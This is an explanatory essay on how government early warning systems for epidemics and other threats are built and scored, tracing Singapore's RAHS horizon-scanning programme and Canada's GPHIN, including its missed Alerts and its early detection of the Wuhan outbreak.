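# The track record of government early warning software and what it implies for monitoring AI

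## How early warning software works and how it is scored

An early warning system combines data, software and people, and is meant to detect a threat soon enough for someone to act on it. Tide gauges and radar stations are older examples. Since the 1990s, governments have also funded systems that scan news stories, official bulletins, search queries or social media posts for possible signs of an epidemic, a riot or a war. Some of the longest-running examples are in public health. ProMED-mail, a mailing list on which specialists share reports of outbreaks, started in 1994. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) followed in 1997, the same year the World Health Organization (WHO) set up its first dedicated system for watching outbreaks worldwide. Intelligence agencies later funded software that forecasts protests and armed conflict, and organisations that track harm from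 AI systems now scan the news in much the same way.

Epidemiologists classify these systems by the data they use. Indicator-based surveillance tracks routinely collected, structured data, such as weekly counts of laboratory-confirmed influenza. Event-based surveillance searches news, rumours and other unstructured reports for events that may be a health risk. The European Union uses both. According to *Focus, vigilance, resilience*, a paper on EU disease surveillance, national experts send case data to a central agency, which checks and compiles them, while the agency's staff screen online sources several times a day. Case counts are cleaner data, but they often arrive late and cover only a few diseases, as Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) point out in *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*. They also work badly for previously unknown pathogens.

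Early warning systems also differ in whether they detect events that have already begun or forecast future ones. HealthMap, a website that Harvard researchers launched in 2006, plots news reports of outbreaks on a map. The people in those reports are already ill, so HealthMap is early only in the sense that it may beat the official announcement. A forecast needs a date and a place, preferably with a probability, before anyone can mark it right or wrong. Horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later, is hard to score because it starts without a fixed list of threats, so nobody has said in advance what would count as a hit.

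### From raw reports to a decision

A report passes through roughly eight stages before anyone acts on it, and a real warning can drop out at each.

Early warning software first collects information, and no later stage can recover what it failed to collect. Ganser and colleagues compared HealthMap with laboratory data on influenza in 24 countries. They found few HealthMap reports from twelve of the countries, including Germany, Iran and Thailand, and in all twelve HealthMap did not search for news in the national language.

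The software then removes duplicates, because one news agency story may appear in dozens of newspapers. *The Medicine Quality Monitoring Globe* describes a system that gathers news of fake and substandard medicines and counts two reports as one when 90% of their headline text matches. Such a rule leaves in the French and Arabic versions of a single story, and it could discard a report of a second outbreak whose headline differs from the first only in the name of the town.

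The software then labels each remaining report by disease, place and type of story, and these labels determine what a user sees. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Keller, Blench and colleagues, 2009) listed five types of story that HealthMap used at the time. The map showed only "breaking news". The types it left out included "warning", which covered first concerns that a disease might emerge, for instance after a natural disaster.

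Many systems also give each report a relevance score, which estimates how likely it is to matter, and handle reports above and below a threshold differently. GPHIN, for example, published high-scoring articles automatically and passed lower-scoring ones to an analyst, who could publish them, send out an alert or dismiss them.

At the human review stage, often called triage, surveillance officers in Afghanistan ask whether the report could point to a genuine public health event and whether someone has already reported it, according to the case study *Strengthening event-based surveillance (EBS)*. WHO analysts can discard the report, watch it for up to a week or two, or designate it a true signal and ask for verification, according to Hamblion, Saad and colleagues (2023) in *Global public health intelligence*.

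Human moderators seem to help early warning systems detect outbreaks sooner, though the evidence depends on which reports are counted. *Factors Influencing Performance of Internet-Based Biosurveillance Systems Used in Epidemic Intelligence* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2014) compared six systems on the same outbreaks. Systems with human moderators had a 53% higher rate of early detection when the researchers counted only reports that a system had found itself. When they counted all reports, the six performed about equally, probably because the mainly automated systems took between 39% and 49% of their reports from other systems in the study, while the moderated ones took about 1%.

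Verification means checking whether the report is true. WHO asks the country concerned, through WHO's local offices or through a national contact point that every member state must keep open, and only a verified signal becomes an "event". Verification depends on the cooperation of governments, which may fear for their trade and tourism. It also depends on staff. *Evaluating event-based surveillance capacity in Africa* (Tetuh, Salyer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 34 countries that had some form of event-based surveillance. Twenty scored zero on verifying most signals within 24 hours, and 28 scored zero on completing most risk assessments within 24 hours of verification.

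Risk assessment turns a verified event into a judgement of likelihood and harm. WHO considers the effect on health, the risk of international spread, the chance of trade or travel restrictions and how unusual the event is. Someone then has to decide what to do. In an invented but typical example from Hamblion and colleagues, an analyst spots a news item about deaths from fever, vomiting and diarrhoea in a province where cholera is rare. Disease experts agree that it looks unusual, and the health ministry confirms it the next day. A fuller risk assessment takes another two or three days, during which WHO decides to inform its member states. Even when nothing goes wrong, three or four days pass before member states begin to act.

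WHO teams screened about 666,000 raw signals in the week of 15–21 June 2026, according to WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026). Thirty-six of these met the threshold for closer assessment, 23 went on for operational attention, and WHO verified four new events. For 17–23 August, WHO reported 604,275 signals screened, 31 assessed, 21 escalated and two new events verified. Many raw signals repeat one another, and an event verified in one week may have surfaced in an earlier one, so each count is not strictly a subset of the one before it. The figures also don't measure how many real threats were among the discarded reports, because WHO would have to check those reports to find out.

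Small losses add up along such a chain. If each of the eight stages passed on 90% of real warnings, and failed independently of the others, only 43% would reach the end. Most published evaluations of warning software cover only the early stages, so the whole chain can perform poorly even when the software scores well.

### What the scores measure

To score a system, researchers need an independent record of what happened. They often call this reference list a gold standard, but it can be incomplete. For their 2014 comparison of six systems, Barboza and colleagues started with the 132 events that the French public health institute had published in its weekly bulletin during 2010 and dropped 46, mostly global overviews and follow-ups, leaving 86. A list like this cannot include an outbreak that no authority confirmed, so a system that detected one gets no credit, and its alert may even count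 as an error.

Recall, which epidemiologists call sensitivity, is the share of events on the reference list that the system flagged. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of alerts that are correct. A high score on either measure can come with a low score on the other. For example, a system that flags everything has perfect recall but usually low precision.

Precision also depends on what counts as a correct alert. *Assessment of electronic disease early warning system for improved disease surveillance*, an evaluation of Yemen's system, reports a precision of 75% for 2013, because staff verified 1,561 of the 2,075 text-message alerts as true. Only six of those true alerts were confirmed outbreaks, so precision would be below 1% if a correct alert had to be a confirmed outbreak.

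*Evaluation of Epidemic Intelligence Systems Integrated in the Early Alerting and Reporting* (Barboza, Vaillant and colleagues, 2013) applied a much stricter rule to reports of H5N1 bird flu in March 2010. An alert counted as right only if it was the system's first report of a real event and came before the official announcement, so duplicates and late reports counted as wrong. By that rule, the six systems that could be scored had a precision between 3% and 24%. Together they produced 788 signals, of which 21 were right, so someone using all six would have read about 37 signals for each useful one. The study's 3% cannot sensibly be compared with Yemen's 75%, although both are called precision.

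Lead time is how long before an event, or before its public report, the warning comes. The figure depends heavily on which of the two is used. The bird flu study found that seven systems together picked up events an average of 10.2 days before the official international report, but official reports themselves come late. Ganser and colleagues measured against the start of the outbreak instead. They looked for jumps in the number of influenza stories and found a match for 175 of 238 outbreaks, a recall of 74%, but only 22 of the 238, or 9%, were detected within two weeks of onset. Counting stories is a crude method, and an analyst who read them might do better. Still, recall that ignores timing can make a system look useful when most of its alerts come too late to help.

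Systems that issue probabilities need another measure, such as the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. (An older version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles every score.) A low score is weak evidence of skill when the event is rare. If protests occur in 5% of weeks, a forecaster who says 5% every week scores 0.0475 without knowing anything about a particular week, so it is more useful to compare a system's score with the score of that constant forecast.

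### Why most alerts about rare threats are false

The 5% in that example is a base rate: how often the event happens anyway, before any warning is taken into account. It has a large effect on precision, and people routinely leave it out. The calculation also needs the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items that the system flags. (This differs from the share of alerts that are false, with which it is easily confused.) Then:

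precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose early warning software screens 10,000 news items, of which 10 describe real threats, a base rate of 0.1%. Its recall is 90%, so it flags 9 of the 10 real threats. Its false-alarm rate is 1%, so it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless items. Only about one in twelve of its 109 alerts is real, even though most people would call software with these rates accurate.

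Even if the software had perfect recall and caught all ten threats, only one alert in eleven would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would bring the share close to one in two. Axelsson (2000) made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, about software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. He argued that when attacks are rare, the false-alarm rate limits the detector's performance, and the rate it needs may be unattainably low. If 100 of the 10,000 items were real threats, nearly half of the same software's alerts would be right, so a precision figure from one setting also does not carry over to another.

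Operators can choose how many alerts they get by moving the threshold on the relevance score. With the same 10,000 items, the trade might look like this:

| Threshold | Real threats flagged (of 10) | False-alarm rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 0.05% | 5 | 1 in 2 |
| Middle | 9 | 1% | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| Loose | 10 | 10% | 999 | 1 in 101 |

Moving from the middle setting to the loose one catches the tenth threat but adds about 900 false alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the threat. An alert is worth checking when the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm a timely response would prevent, outweighs the resources used to check it. For a possible pandemic, one real alert in a hundred may be an excellent rate. But staff have limited hours, and people who have checked ninety false alerts in a row tend to read the next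 one less carefully.

Nobody can directly calculate the false-alarm rate of a system that scans the web, because that requires counting the harmless items the system correctly ignored. As the bird flu researchers noted, no one knows how many reports the internet holds. Evaluations of such systems therefore tend to report recall and precision instead.

### Past data and forecasts made in advance

The easiest way to test a warning system is to run it on historical data, but the results usually make it look better than it is. Developers who know how events turned out can adjust the software, knowingly or not, until it fits those events. The archived data may include corrections that weren't available at the time. Researchers also tend to pick periods in which something happened, so the test leaves out the quiet months when false alarms would occur.

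Even an honest search of past alerts has an advantage over an analyst on duty, because the searcher knows what to look for. Barboza and colleagues tested both approaches on the bird flu events. When they reviewed everything the systems had flagged during the month, in conditions close to daily use, each system had detected between 31% and 38% of the events before the official report. When they searched for each event by name, the range was 38% to 72%. Argus's figure rose from 31% to 72%, while Puls's did not change. Part of the gap arises because the first count left out anything a system had found before the month began, and the researchers warn that this count is probably too low. They also attribute part of the gap to the difficulty of spotting relevant items in a large volume of noise, which a search by name avoids.

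Scoring forecasts submitted before the event removes most of the advantages a system has when it is tested on past events. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that was scored this way while forecasting protests in Latin America for the US intelligence research agency IARPA. EMBERS emailed each warning on the day it produced it, so its developer could not revise it afterwards, and a separate organisation, MITRE, scored the warnings every month against a list of protests compiled from newspapers. A system tested like this can use only the data available at the time, and it must keep running through quiet weeks, when each needless warning counts against it. The scores still depend on the reference list and on how loosely the scorers match forecasts to events. They also take time to collect. Protests in Latin America happen daily, so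 a few months are enough to judge a system that forecasts them, but a system that forecasts pandemics could run for decades before enough had occurred to tell skill from luck.

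## Singapore's Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme

Singapore launched its Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme (RAHS) in 2004 to look for early signs of serious threats to the country, such as epidemics, terrorist plots and financial crashes. Horizon scanning is hard to evaluate, and the government has published little that would help anyone evaluate RAHS.

Since the late 1980s, Singapore's planners had written scenarios, which are stories about several ways the world might develop, using a technique they learned from the oil company Shell. Peter Ho, a senior official who later headed the civil service, came to doubt the method after a series of shocks. In GovInsider's *Revealed*, he lists the 1997 Asian financial crisis, the 2001 discovery of a cell of the militant network Jemaah Islamiyah in Singapore, and the 2003 SARS epidemic. *Conversations for the Future* (2011),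 an official history from Singapore's Public Service Division, reports that a round of national scenarios took about two years, with little chance to update it along the way. The scenarios also tended to extend existing trends, which left out sudden breaks. Ho wanted a system that would search many sources for faint early signs of a shock, which he called weak signals.

In 2005, Ho said the SARS epidemic had surprised his government but was "not a fundamental surprise", because officials knew that such a thing could happen (Barr, 2020). Singapore's failure in 2003 was therefore at least partly a failure to prepare for a known risk, and software that looks for new risks does little to prevent that kind of failure.

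### What came from Total Information Awareness

Several outsiders advised Ho, and a workshop in 2004 brought their ideas together. John Petersen, an American futurist, studied "wild cards", unlikely events with very large effects, and proposed a centre for anticipating surprises. Jeff Jonas, later of IBM, had built software that linked separate databases to find hidden connections between records. John Poindexter, a retired admiral and Ronald Reagan's former national security adviser, was running the Total Information Awareness (TIA) project in 2002 at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

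Poindexter thought that people planning a terrorist attack leave traces in ordinary records, such as travel bookings and card payments, and that software searching many databases at once could recognise the pattern. Nobody could tell in advance whose records mattered, so the software would have to search everyone's. Civil liberties groups and members of both parties in Congress objected. In February 2003 Congress barred the Pentagon from using the system on Americans without congressional approval. That summer, senators learned that Poindexter's office was also planning an online market in which traders could bet on political events in the Middle East, possibly including assassinations, and he resigned. In September Congress cut off the project's funding, though it let intelligence agencies keep some of the tools for use against foreign targets.

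Privacy was the main objection to TIA. Congress acted before anyone had published evidence that the method could pick out real plots, so Singapore took up an untested idea. The Public Service Division's history traces RAHS's interest in large-scale searching to TIA. Harris (2014) adds in *The Social Laboratory*, a *Foreign Policy* article, that TIA influenced the software's "cognitive model", which was meant to imitate how people reason. However, RAHS was supposed to find trends and looming crises, whereas TIA was supposed to find individual plotters in records of their transactions.

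### What the software did for an analyst

The National Security Coordination Secretariat, created in the Prime Minister's Office in July 2004, ran the programme. Analysts started with a shared database of "articles". Software collected some of these from the web, including news reports, blog posts, Facebook updates and tweets, and analysts uploaded others by hand. Officials would not tell Harris exactly what else they monitored, and he noted that Singapore's privacy laws would have placed few limits on them.

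Other tools helped the analyst interpret the collection. Information-extraction software, which typically labels the people, places and subjects in a text, reduced the amount anyone had to read, and charts displayed the results. The analyst could then build a model of linked factors. It might connect drought to a poor harvest, the harvest to an export ban, and the ban to food prices in Singapore, giving the analyst a reason to follow news of droughts. In 2007 the secretariat let 30 business students at the Singapore Management University use the software to draw such models of the risks in trading farm commodities, from production to final delivery. Each student had a RAHS specialist as a mentor (SMU, 2007). The following year, students at another university used the software to look back at the Asian financial crisis (SMU, 2008).

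The software also stored models and discussions so that people in other ministries could find and reuse them. Analysts used these materials to write narratives about how a threat might develop. A narrative can be useful without a probability or a date, but then nobody can score it.

The programme drifted away from detection. In January 2012 the secretariat reorganised it into three centres, one to write publications for policymakers, one to train officials and support their projects, and one to develop the software. Brockmann interviewed the programme's director, Lock Pin Chew, for *Integrating Foresight into Policy* (2013). Chew hoped that the programme's tools would become the "Microsoft Office" of foresight work, available on phones and tablets. The projects he mentioned included one on public feeling about housing, one on schools, and an "immersive arts" exercise in which citizens imagined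 how they would want to be governed in 2022. These projects may have been worthwhile, but they had little to do with detecting threats like SARS.

### The SARS simulation

The main published evidence that this approach can detect a threat early is a test that Ho and his colleagues ran a few months after SARS had subsided. They applied Poindexter's ideas to see whether they could have seen the epidemic coming. Ho told Harris that a big-data system could have spotted signs of an outbreak two months before the virus arrived, if Singapore had already installed one. Ho would not reveal what information the team used. Harris mentions reports of unexplained lung infections in China as the kind of clue analysts might have pieced together.

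The timing is plausible because there were already cases to detect in Guangdong two months before SARS reached Singapore. The disease appeared in that southern Chinese province in November 2002, and the first infected travellers came home to Singapore in late February 2003.

The test doesn't show that an analyst on duty that December would have found it. Ho's team was working with past data and knew which disease, country and months to look at. The published account also gives no count of false alarms. Pneumonia is common in China every winter, so a system that flagged every worrying cluster would have detected SARS along with many outbreaks that never became epidemics. Because of the secrecy about the data, readers can't rule out that the team used records officials gathered only after the epidemic, or Chinese reports that became available late, which no system could have had in time. The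 people who ran the test were also making the case for building the system.

The team could have run a better test, even with old data. It could have frozen its archive on twenty different dates, most of them in uneventful months, and asked analysts who did not know the test's purpose to list the ten most worrying items for each date. If the infections in Guangdong had appeared near the top of the list and few other items had looked as alarming, Ho's claim would be much stronger.

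### The search for a warning that someone acted on

Once an early warning system has been in use long enough, it can be judged by its warnings about real events instead of by simulations. But no public source appears to describe a case in which RAHS detected a threat and warned an official who then acted on the warning.

No such case appears even in the sources most likely to include one. The Public Service Division's history, published when the programme was seven years old, describes the origins and aims of RAHS at length without naming a single warning. When Brockmann asked for examples of successful projects with government agencies, Chew mentioned the exercise about 2022, work on cybercrime with Interpol and work on vulnerable communities with the Rockefeller Foundation. *Conversations for the Future*, the Centre for Strategic Futures' sequel to the official history, dates from about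 2017 and lists a competition run with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a conference and a student contest. The Centre, a government think tank that Ho founded in 2009, did credit a different unit, the trade ministry's futures group, with having "presciently" described in 2010 the rise of what are now called gig workers.

Officials' accounts of shocks after 2004 also do not show RAHS helping to detect them. In ETHOS's *Thinking About the Future* (2010), written after the 2008 financial crisis, Ho asked why the government was "still not fully adept in anticipating the future" despite years of workshops and new tools like RAHS. He pointed out that a few people, such as the economist Nouriel Roubini, had foreseen the crisis but been ignored. The melamine scandal, in which an industrial chemical turned up in Chinese milk powder and pet food, shocked Singapore's food regulator so much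 that it set up its own scanning unit in 2010. RAHS had been running for years by then. Whether it missed the problem or its analysts noticed but failed to reach the regulator, the regulator did not get a warning it could use.

Secrecy could explain some of this. RAHS belonged to a national security body, and the public might never hear about a foiled plot. Choo and Fergnani (2022), in *The adoption and institutionalization of governmental foresight practices in Singapore*, call the country's foresight work a "classified" case and caution that their findings from well-placed insiders need further checking. Quiggin (2007), in *The Singapore Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS) Process*, also relied largely on interviews with Ho and two other people close to the programme.

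But the programme was fairly open about its work. It held international conferences with more than 300 participants and lent its software to students. It also badly needed good publicity, since Chew named persuading officials to support foresight work as one of his biggest challenges. Asked what won over sceptics, he talked about publications and workshops. A success on an unclassified subject, such as food prices, would have been more persuasive than either. The most likely explanation is that the programme had few clear successes to report, perhaps none.

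### Is scanning worth doing for its effect on officials?

Ho thinks this kind of criticism asks for the wrong thing. He has always denied that RAHS was meant to predict the future, and wrote that "good scenarios should facilitate better decisions, not better predictions." In his view, governments miss warnings mainly because of how officials think and how ministries work. Officials discount harm that lies far in the future, dismiss evidence that contradicts their beliefs, and keep information inside their own ministry. They also get little reward for preparing for a rare disaster that never happens. He values scanning because it makes officials practise asking "what if" together, and a shared software platform gives them a place to do it.

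This defence has some merit. As the Roubini example suggests, a perfect detector would have been useless to a government that had decided not to listen. But the defence covers only part of what RAHS was for. In 2007 the government described it as software to help analysts "pick up weak signals of worrying trends, crises and major turning points". Ng's 2013 slides from the Centre, *Whole-of-government integrated risk management in Singapore*, listed three purposes, the first of which was detecting emergent threats and opportunities. The other two were collaboration between agencies and help with information overload and bias. It is fair to judge the programme on all three.

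The best evidence for a wider effect on officials is that the practice spread. Three ministries had futures units before the Centre set up a network of senior officials in October 2009. By about 2017, more than a dozen agencies were doing such work, and over a hundred officials a year were attending the Centre's courses. This is a real change, but ministries had reasons to join a network chaired by the head of the civil service. Attendance is also weak evidence of an effect on decisions. The history reports that several participants in a 2010 workshop for senior decision-makers said it had brought up issues they had not considered. An example of a policy that a ministry then changed would be more convincing.

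Chew's interview gives a reason to doubt that many did. He said officials were often too busy with immediate problems and committed resources only when their bosses were convinced a project was relevant. He recognised the risk in this, because the ideas most likely to challenge a ministry's assumptions are also the least likely to seem relevant to it.

COVID-19 was a much harder test of the defence. In *Limits to Strategic Foresight*, a May 2020 commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, Shashi Jayakumar and Adrian Kuah doubted that a scanning system could have foreseen the pandemic, "and certainly not in its painful detail". They also credited the government with preparing, since its agencies had spent years diversifying the country's food supply and it had opened a national centre for infectious diseases in 2019.

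However, the commentary acknowledged a lapse in judging the risk to dormitories for foreign workers, where most of Singapore's infections in 2020 occurred. Seeing this danger didn't require detecting a weak signal, because the government already knew that thousands of men shared crowded rooms and that a respiratory virus was spreading in the city. Someone had to connect these two facts, which belonged to different ministries, and RAHS and the Centre had spent more than a decade trying to teach that skill.

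One lapse does not prove that the teaching failed, and many other countries made the same mistake with care homes. Singapore's early response also won international praise. Barr attributes that response to the experience of SARS, and the Public Service Division had earlier explained the country's quick reaction to the 2009 flu pandemic in the same way. So in the two cases where officials clearly did behave differently, both sources credit a past disaster. The Division called crises "an expensive way" to correct outdated thinking, and scanning was supposed to correct it without a crisis.

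Jayakumar and Kuah blamed the programme's centralised design. They argued that a single scanning unit inside government is a single point of failure, and that any government will accept only so many unwelcome ideas from its own staff. They proposed a looser network that would include universities, charities and friendly critics, and would treat disagreement about a signal as a reason to examine it more closely. Outsiders might well have raised concerns about the dormitories sooner, but they would still have needed a minister or official willing to listen, and the commentary is vaguer about how to arrange that.

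### From software to Monday meetings

The RAHS software faded from public view without any obvious announcement, and the government does not appear to have said whether anyone still uses it. The Centre's history of about 2017 described the software as one of the programme's "early projects", though several parts of government had used it. McGuinness (2017), in *Internation Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning Symposium (IRAHSS)*, recorded that the programme was still holding its conference in July 2017. The secretariat that ran RAHS is still responsible for identifying emerging security risks. The National Security Coordination Secretariat's *[NSCS] Head (Policy 3)* (2025), a job advertisement, describes that as work for a team that follows developments in several fields and combines what it learns. Many agencies now have their own scanning teams, and the Animal and Veterinary Service scans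 for disease under a biosurveillance framework that dates from 2022.

The Centre for Strategic Futures, which has about ten staff, relies mainly on conversation. According to *Honing Our Edge* (Tse, 2026), the whole team, interns included, has spent an hour every Monday since the start of the year discussing odd recent events, such as human brain cells running data centres in Singapore and American states banning cloud seeding because of conspiracy theories. Staff collect these signals from newsletters, social media, workshops and colleagues in other agencies, and at the meetings they group signals that may point to the same larger change. For instance, they grouped a bar opened by the betting site Polymarket with the popularity of video games that sell random prizes, as signs that gambling is spreading into other parts of life. Some groups become research projects, and others go to different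 teams as notices of emerging issues.

Tse says many other scanning teams now use AI, but doubts that it does this part of the job well. Tse argues that signals are by definition recent or local, so an AI system's training data will contain little about them and the system will underrate them. This argument is incomplete, because current systems can read today's news. Their judgments of what is unusual may still depend on older data, but Tse describes no comparison between the team's choices and a model's. Tse also doesn't mention any plan to check which signals turned out to matter. The team could do this with little effort by recording the date and what it expects to happen for each group of signals, then reviewing them in five years.

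## Canada's GPHIN and the first reports of COVID-19

The Canadian government has published far more about its early warning system, GPHIN, than Singapore has about its own, mainly because GPHIN went through a pandemic and then two official inquiries. GPHIN is a small unit of the Public Health Agency of Canada, with its own news-scanning software and a team of analysts. The inquiries indicate that a GPHIN analyst noticed the outbreak in Wuhan about as early as anyone outside China did, and that the agency's leaders knew within two days but then underestimated the danger. Many Canadians had instead concluded that their government had given up its early warning, after a newspaper reported in the summer of 2020 that managers had silenced GPHIN months before COVID-19 appeared.

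### From a plague outbreak to the WHO

GPHIN grew out of a 1994 outbreak of pneumonic plague in the Indian city of Surat, which people around the world learned about from television. Ronald St. John, a Canadian health official, thought that software could search the internet for such news and pass it to the WHO, which could then ask the country concerned about it. This account comes from the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021), written by a three-member panel that the health minister had asked to review GPHIN.

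Health Canada (the federal health department) and the WHO began work on a GPHIN prototype in 1997. It covered only English and French sources, and analysts translated anything else by hand. In 2002 the developers widened the search beyond human infections to include animal disease, unsafe food, chemical and radiation accidents, and the aftermath of natural disasters. By the time Canada presented the system at the United Nations in November 2004, it could also process Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish.

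GPHIN's role in the 2003 SARS epidemic mattered mainly for its effect on international law. At the time, countries had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever to the WHO, and the WHO could act only on official reports. GPHIN's monitoring of SARS helped change these rules, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021). Since 2007, the revised International Health Regulations have allowed the WHO to question governments about outbreaks reported in the news. The WHO's routine screening of news reports depends on that change.

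The panel also credits GPHIN with detecting the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic, Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) and Ebola cases early, but it gives no lead times and no count of false alarms. The successes may well be real, but they are better evidence of GPHIN's reputation than of its accuracy. In 2018 a WHO assessment gave Canada the top score for surveillance and described GPHIN as a foundation of early warning worldwide. GPHIN also supplies about 20% of the input to EIOS, the WHO's system for scanning open sources.

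### What the analysts read

GPHIN's software collects about 7,000 articles a day, translates foreign-language ones into English, and scores them for relevance, allowing for figurative language such as "Bieber Fever." Analysts review about 3,500 of the articles and publish between 1,000 and 1,500 in a database that subscribers can search. Before the pandemic, only five to ten articles a day, roughly one in a thousand of those collected, made it into the Daily Report, a summary that just under 500 Canadian officials receive by email at 8:30 each morning.

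Dow Jones's Factiva, a commercial service, supplies 84% of GPHIN's input. Automatic feeds from health bodies and other news sites add 11%, and the rest comes from Twitter, news aggregators and articles that analysts find by hand. The Factiva subscription costs C$1.8 million every two years, about a third of what GPHIN spends. It gives analysts a huge newspaper archive, which they have become very good at searching. But if people are discussing an outbreak online and no newspaper has covered it, GPHIN picks it up only if an analyst happens to see it. A contractor once tried to build a tool to collect social media posts and failed, partly because government computer rules blocked access to some sites.

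GPHIN's staff fell by a third, from the equivalent of 16.4 full-time employees in 2010–11 to 10.9 in 2019–20, the year COVID-19 appeared. Annual spending did not follow the same trend. It ranged from C$2.1 million to C$4.1 million and was C$2.8 million in 2019–20. The government also paid C$7.9 million for a new platform between 2015 and 2019, because a private company had come to own the old one and every change to it had become slow and expensive.

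The new platform came in on time and under budget, but the analysts who used it told the panel that it was slow, sometimes crashed and often froze when they tried to save or publish an article. The National Research Council, which built the platform, had written hundreds of fixes since autumn 2018, but the agency had installed none of them by the time of the review. Managers said they were waiting to move the platform to a new server, and then that the pandemic had delayed the move. The panel did not accept this as a reason to hold back every improvement for more than two years.

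Staffing also left gaps in the week. The analysts worked from 6 am to midnight on weekdays and from 2 pm to midnight on Sundays. The software kept collecting reports at other times, but one that came in just after midnight on Friday night could wait 38 hours before an analyst read it.

### How managers stopped the Alerts

GPHIN sends its Daily Report only to people in Canada, but its Alerts also go abroad. An Alert is an email with a link to one article about a health event outside Canada. In November 2020, 982 people received Alerts, more than half of them abroad. To decide whether an event deserves an Alert, analysts ask four questions from the International Health Regulations: is the event unusual, is its effect on health serious, might it spread to other countries, and might it lead to limits on travel or trade? They also judge whether the source is credible, but they leave verification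 to the WHO.

The word "Alert" therefore overstates what GPHIN was sending. WHO guidance defines an alert as an event that has been verified and assessed and needs a response, and the panel thought "signals" would be a better name for GPHIN's Alerts. The mismatch helps explain why managers were nervous about them. Some feared that readers would take an Alert for the Canadian government's official view of events in another country, and a few people thought that some Alerts had been premature or unnecessary. These worries were reasonable for an unverified message that could embarrass a foreign government. But some of the senior managers who directly oversaw GPHIN could not tell the panel what Alerts were for or who received them. Managers had changed often in the preceding five years, and fewer of the staff around GPHIN had a background in public health.

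Analysts issued 887 Alerts in 2009, largely about the flu pandemic, and 198 in 2013, when a new strain of bird flu appeared in China. In most other years of that decade they issued between 21 and 90. Most of the 2009 Alerts must have been updates on an already well-known pandemic, so the totals are a poor measure of how many new threats GPHIN found.

In early 2019 the agency raised the approval level for Alerts to vice-president. An analyst who wanted to send out a link to a newspaper article now needed the consent of an executive four levels up, above the unit's manager, a director and a director general. The panel found no written order, only emails from early April in which analysts and managers discussed the upcoming change, and it could not establish who had asked for the change or why. Managers did not tell the analysts how to seek the new approval.

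GPHIN issued an Alert in May 2019 and did not issue another until August 2020. The panel learned of three recent cases in which analysts had proposed an Alert and managers had not issued it. In one, new information cast doubt on the report while it awaited approval. In another, local health authorities had already reported the event. In the third, a director general refused without giving a reason. Only the last looks like plain obstruction, and the delay in the first case probably spared subscribers a false alarm. Still, the drop from at least 21 Alerts in a normal year to almost none is too large for careful checking to explain.

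### Who noticed the Wuhan pneumonia

At least four organisations outside China noticed the outbreak within hours of each other, using very different methods. ProMED, a mailing list for specialists, relies entirely on people. Its volunteers read reports in 32 countries, and its moderators write to nearly 80,000 subscribers. HealthMap, run from Boston Children's Hospital, is fully automated and takes in ProMED posts, Google and Baidu news and official sources. BlueDot, a private Canadian company, combines news with data on flights, mobile phones and climate to tell paying clients where a disease might spread next. GPHIN falls between ProMED and HealthMap, because its software filters the news before analysts read it.

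The table gives Ottawa time, except for the WHO's entry on 31 December, which uses the date in China. Wuhan is 13 hours ahead, so it was late morning on 31 December there when the GPHIN analyst saw the story.

| When | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2019, 10:30 pm | GPHIN | The analyst on duty notices reports of pneumonia in Wuhan |
| 30 December, 11:12 pm | HealthMap | The software sends an automatic alert |
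| 30 December, just before midnight | ProMED | Moderators publish a post and ask for more information |
| 30 December, by the panel's account | BlueDot | The company identifies the outbreak |
| 31 December | WHO | Its office in China notices a statement from Wuhan's health commission |
| 31 December, morning | GPHIN | The Daily Report cites two news articles about the outbreak |
| 1 January 2020, about 9 am | GPHIN | A Special Report reaches the agency's president and chief public health officer |
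| 2 January | Canada | The chief public health officer informs her provincial counterparts |
| 3 January | Canada | The agency asks the WHO for more information |
| 5 January | WHO | It posts its first notice to member states on a secure site |

The first four reports came so close together because they all depended on the same leak. On 30 December Wuhan's health commission sent the city's hospitals an urgent notice about pneumonia of unknown cause. Copies spread on Chinese social media, and newspapers picked up the story. The order of the four reports is therefore weak evidence of which method is best. None of them came early in the outbreak, since people in Wuhan had been falling ill for weeks.

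HealthMap's software was fast but rated the seriousness of its alert at only three out of five. ProMED's post came later and contained more detail. One of its editors had started work on the post hours before, after a contact emailed her about what people were saying online. GPHIN was partly lucky in its timing, because the news broke on a Monday and the analyst saw it 90 minutes before the shift ended.

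### Did the missing Alerts cost Canada its warning?

The *Globe and Mail* made the charge first, reporting that the agency had halted GPHIN's work because the government wanted to concentrate on domestic matters. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ottawa revives its global disease monitoring agency* (2020) repeated this and added that the government had "quietly re-launched" a system it had "effectively shut down" in May 2019. Opposition politicians made the same accusation. Because the approval rule had changed, the Alerts had stopped and a pandemic had followed, many people naturally assumed that these events were causally linked.

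GPHIN's analysts went on reading the news and sending out the Daily Report, so "shut down" overstates what happened. The panel saw "no evidence" that GPHIN could have identified the outbreak earlier. After the first reports, the analysts searched the previous months' data for anything they had missed and found nothing. Their search is weaker evidence because they were checking their own work, but they were on bad terms with management, and finding a signal held back by the new approval rule would have proved their point.

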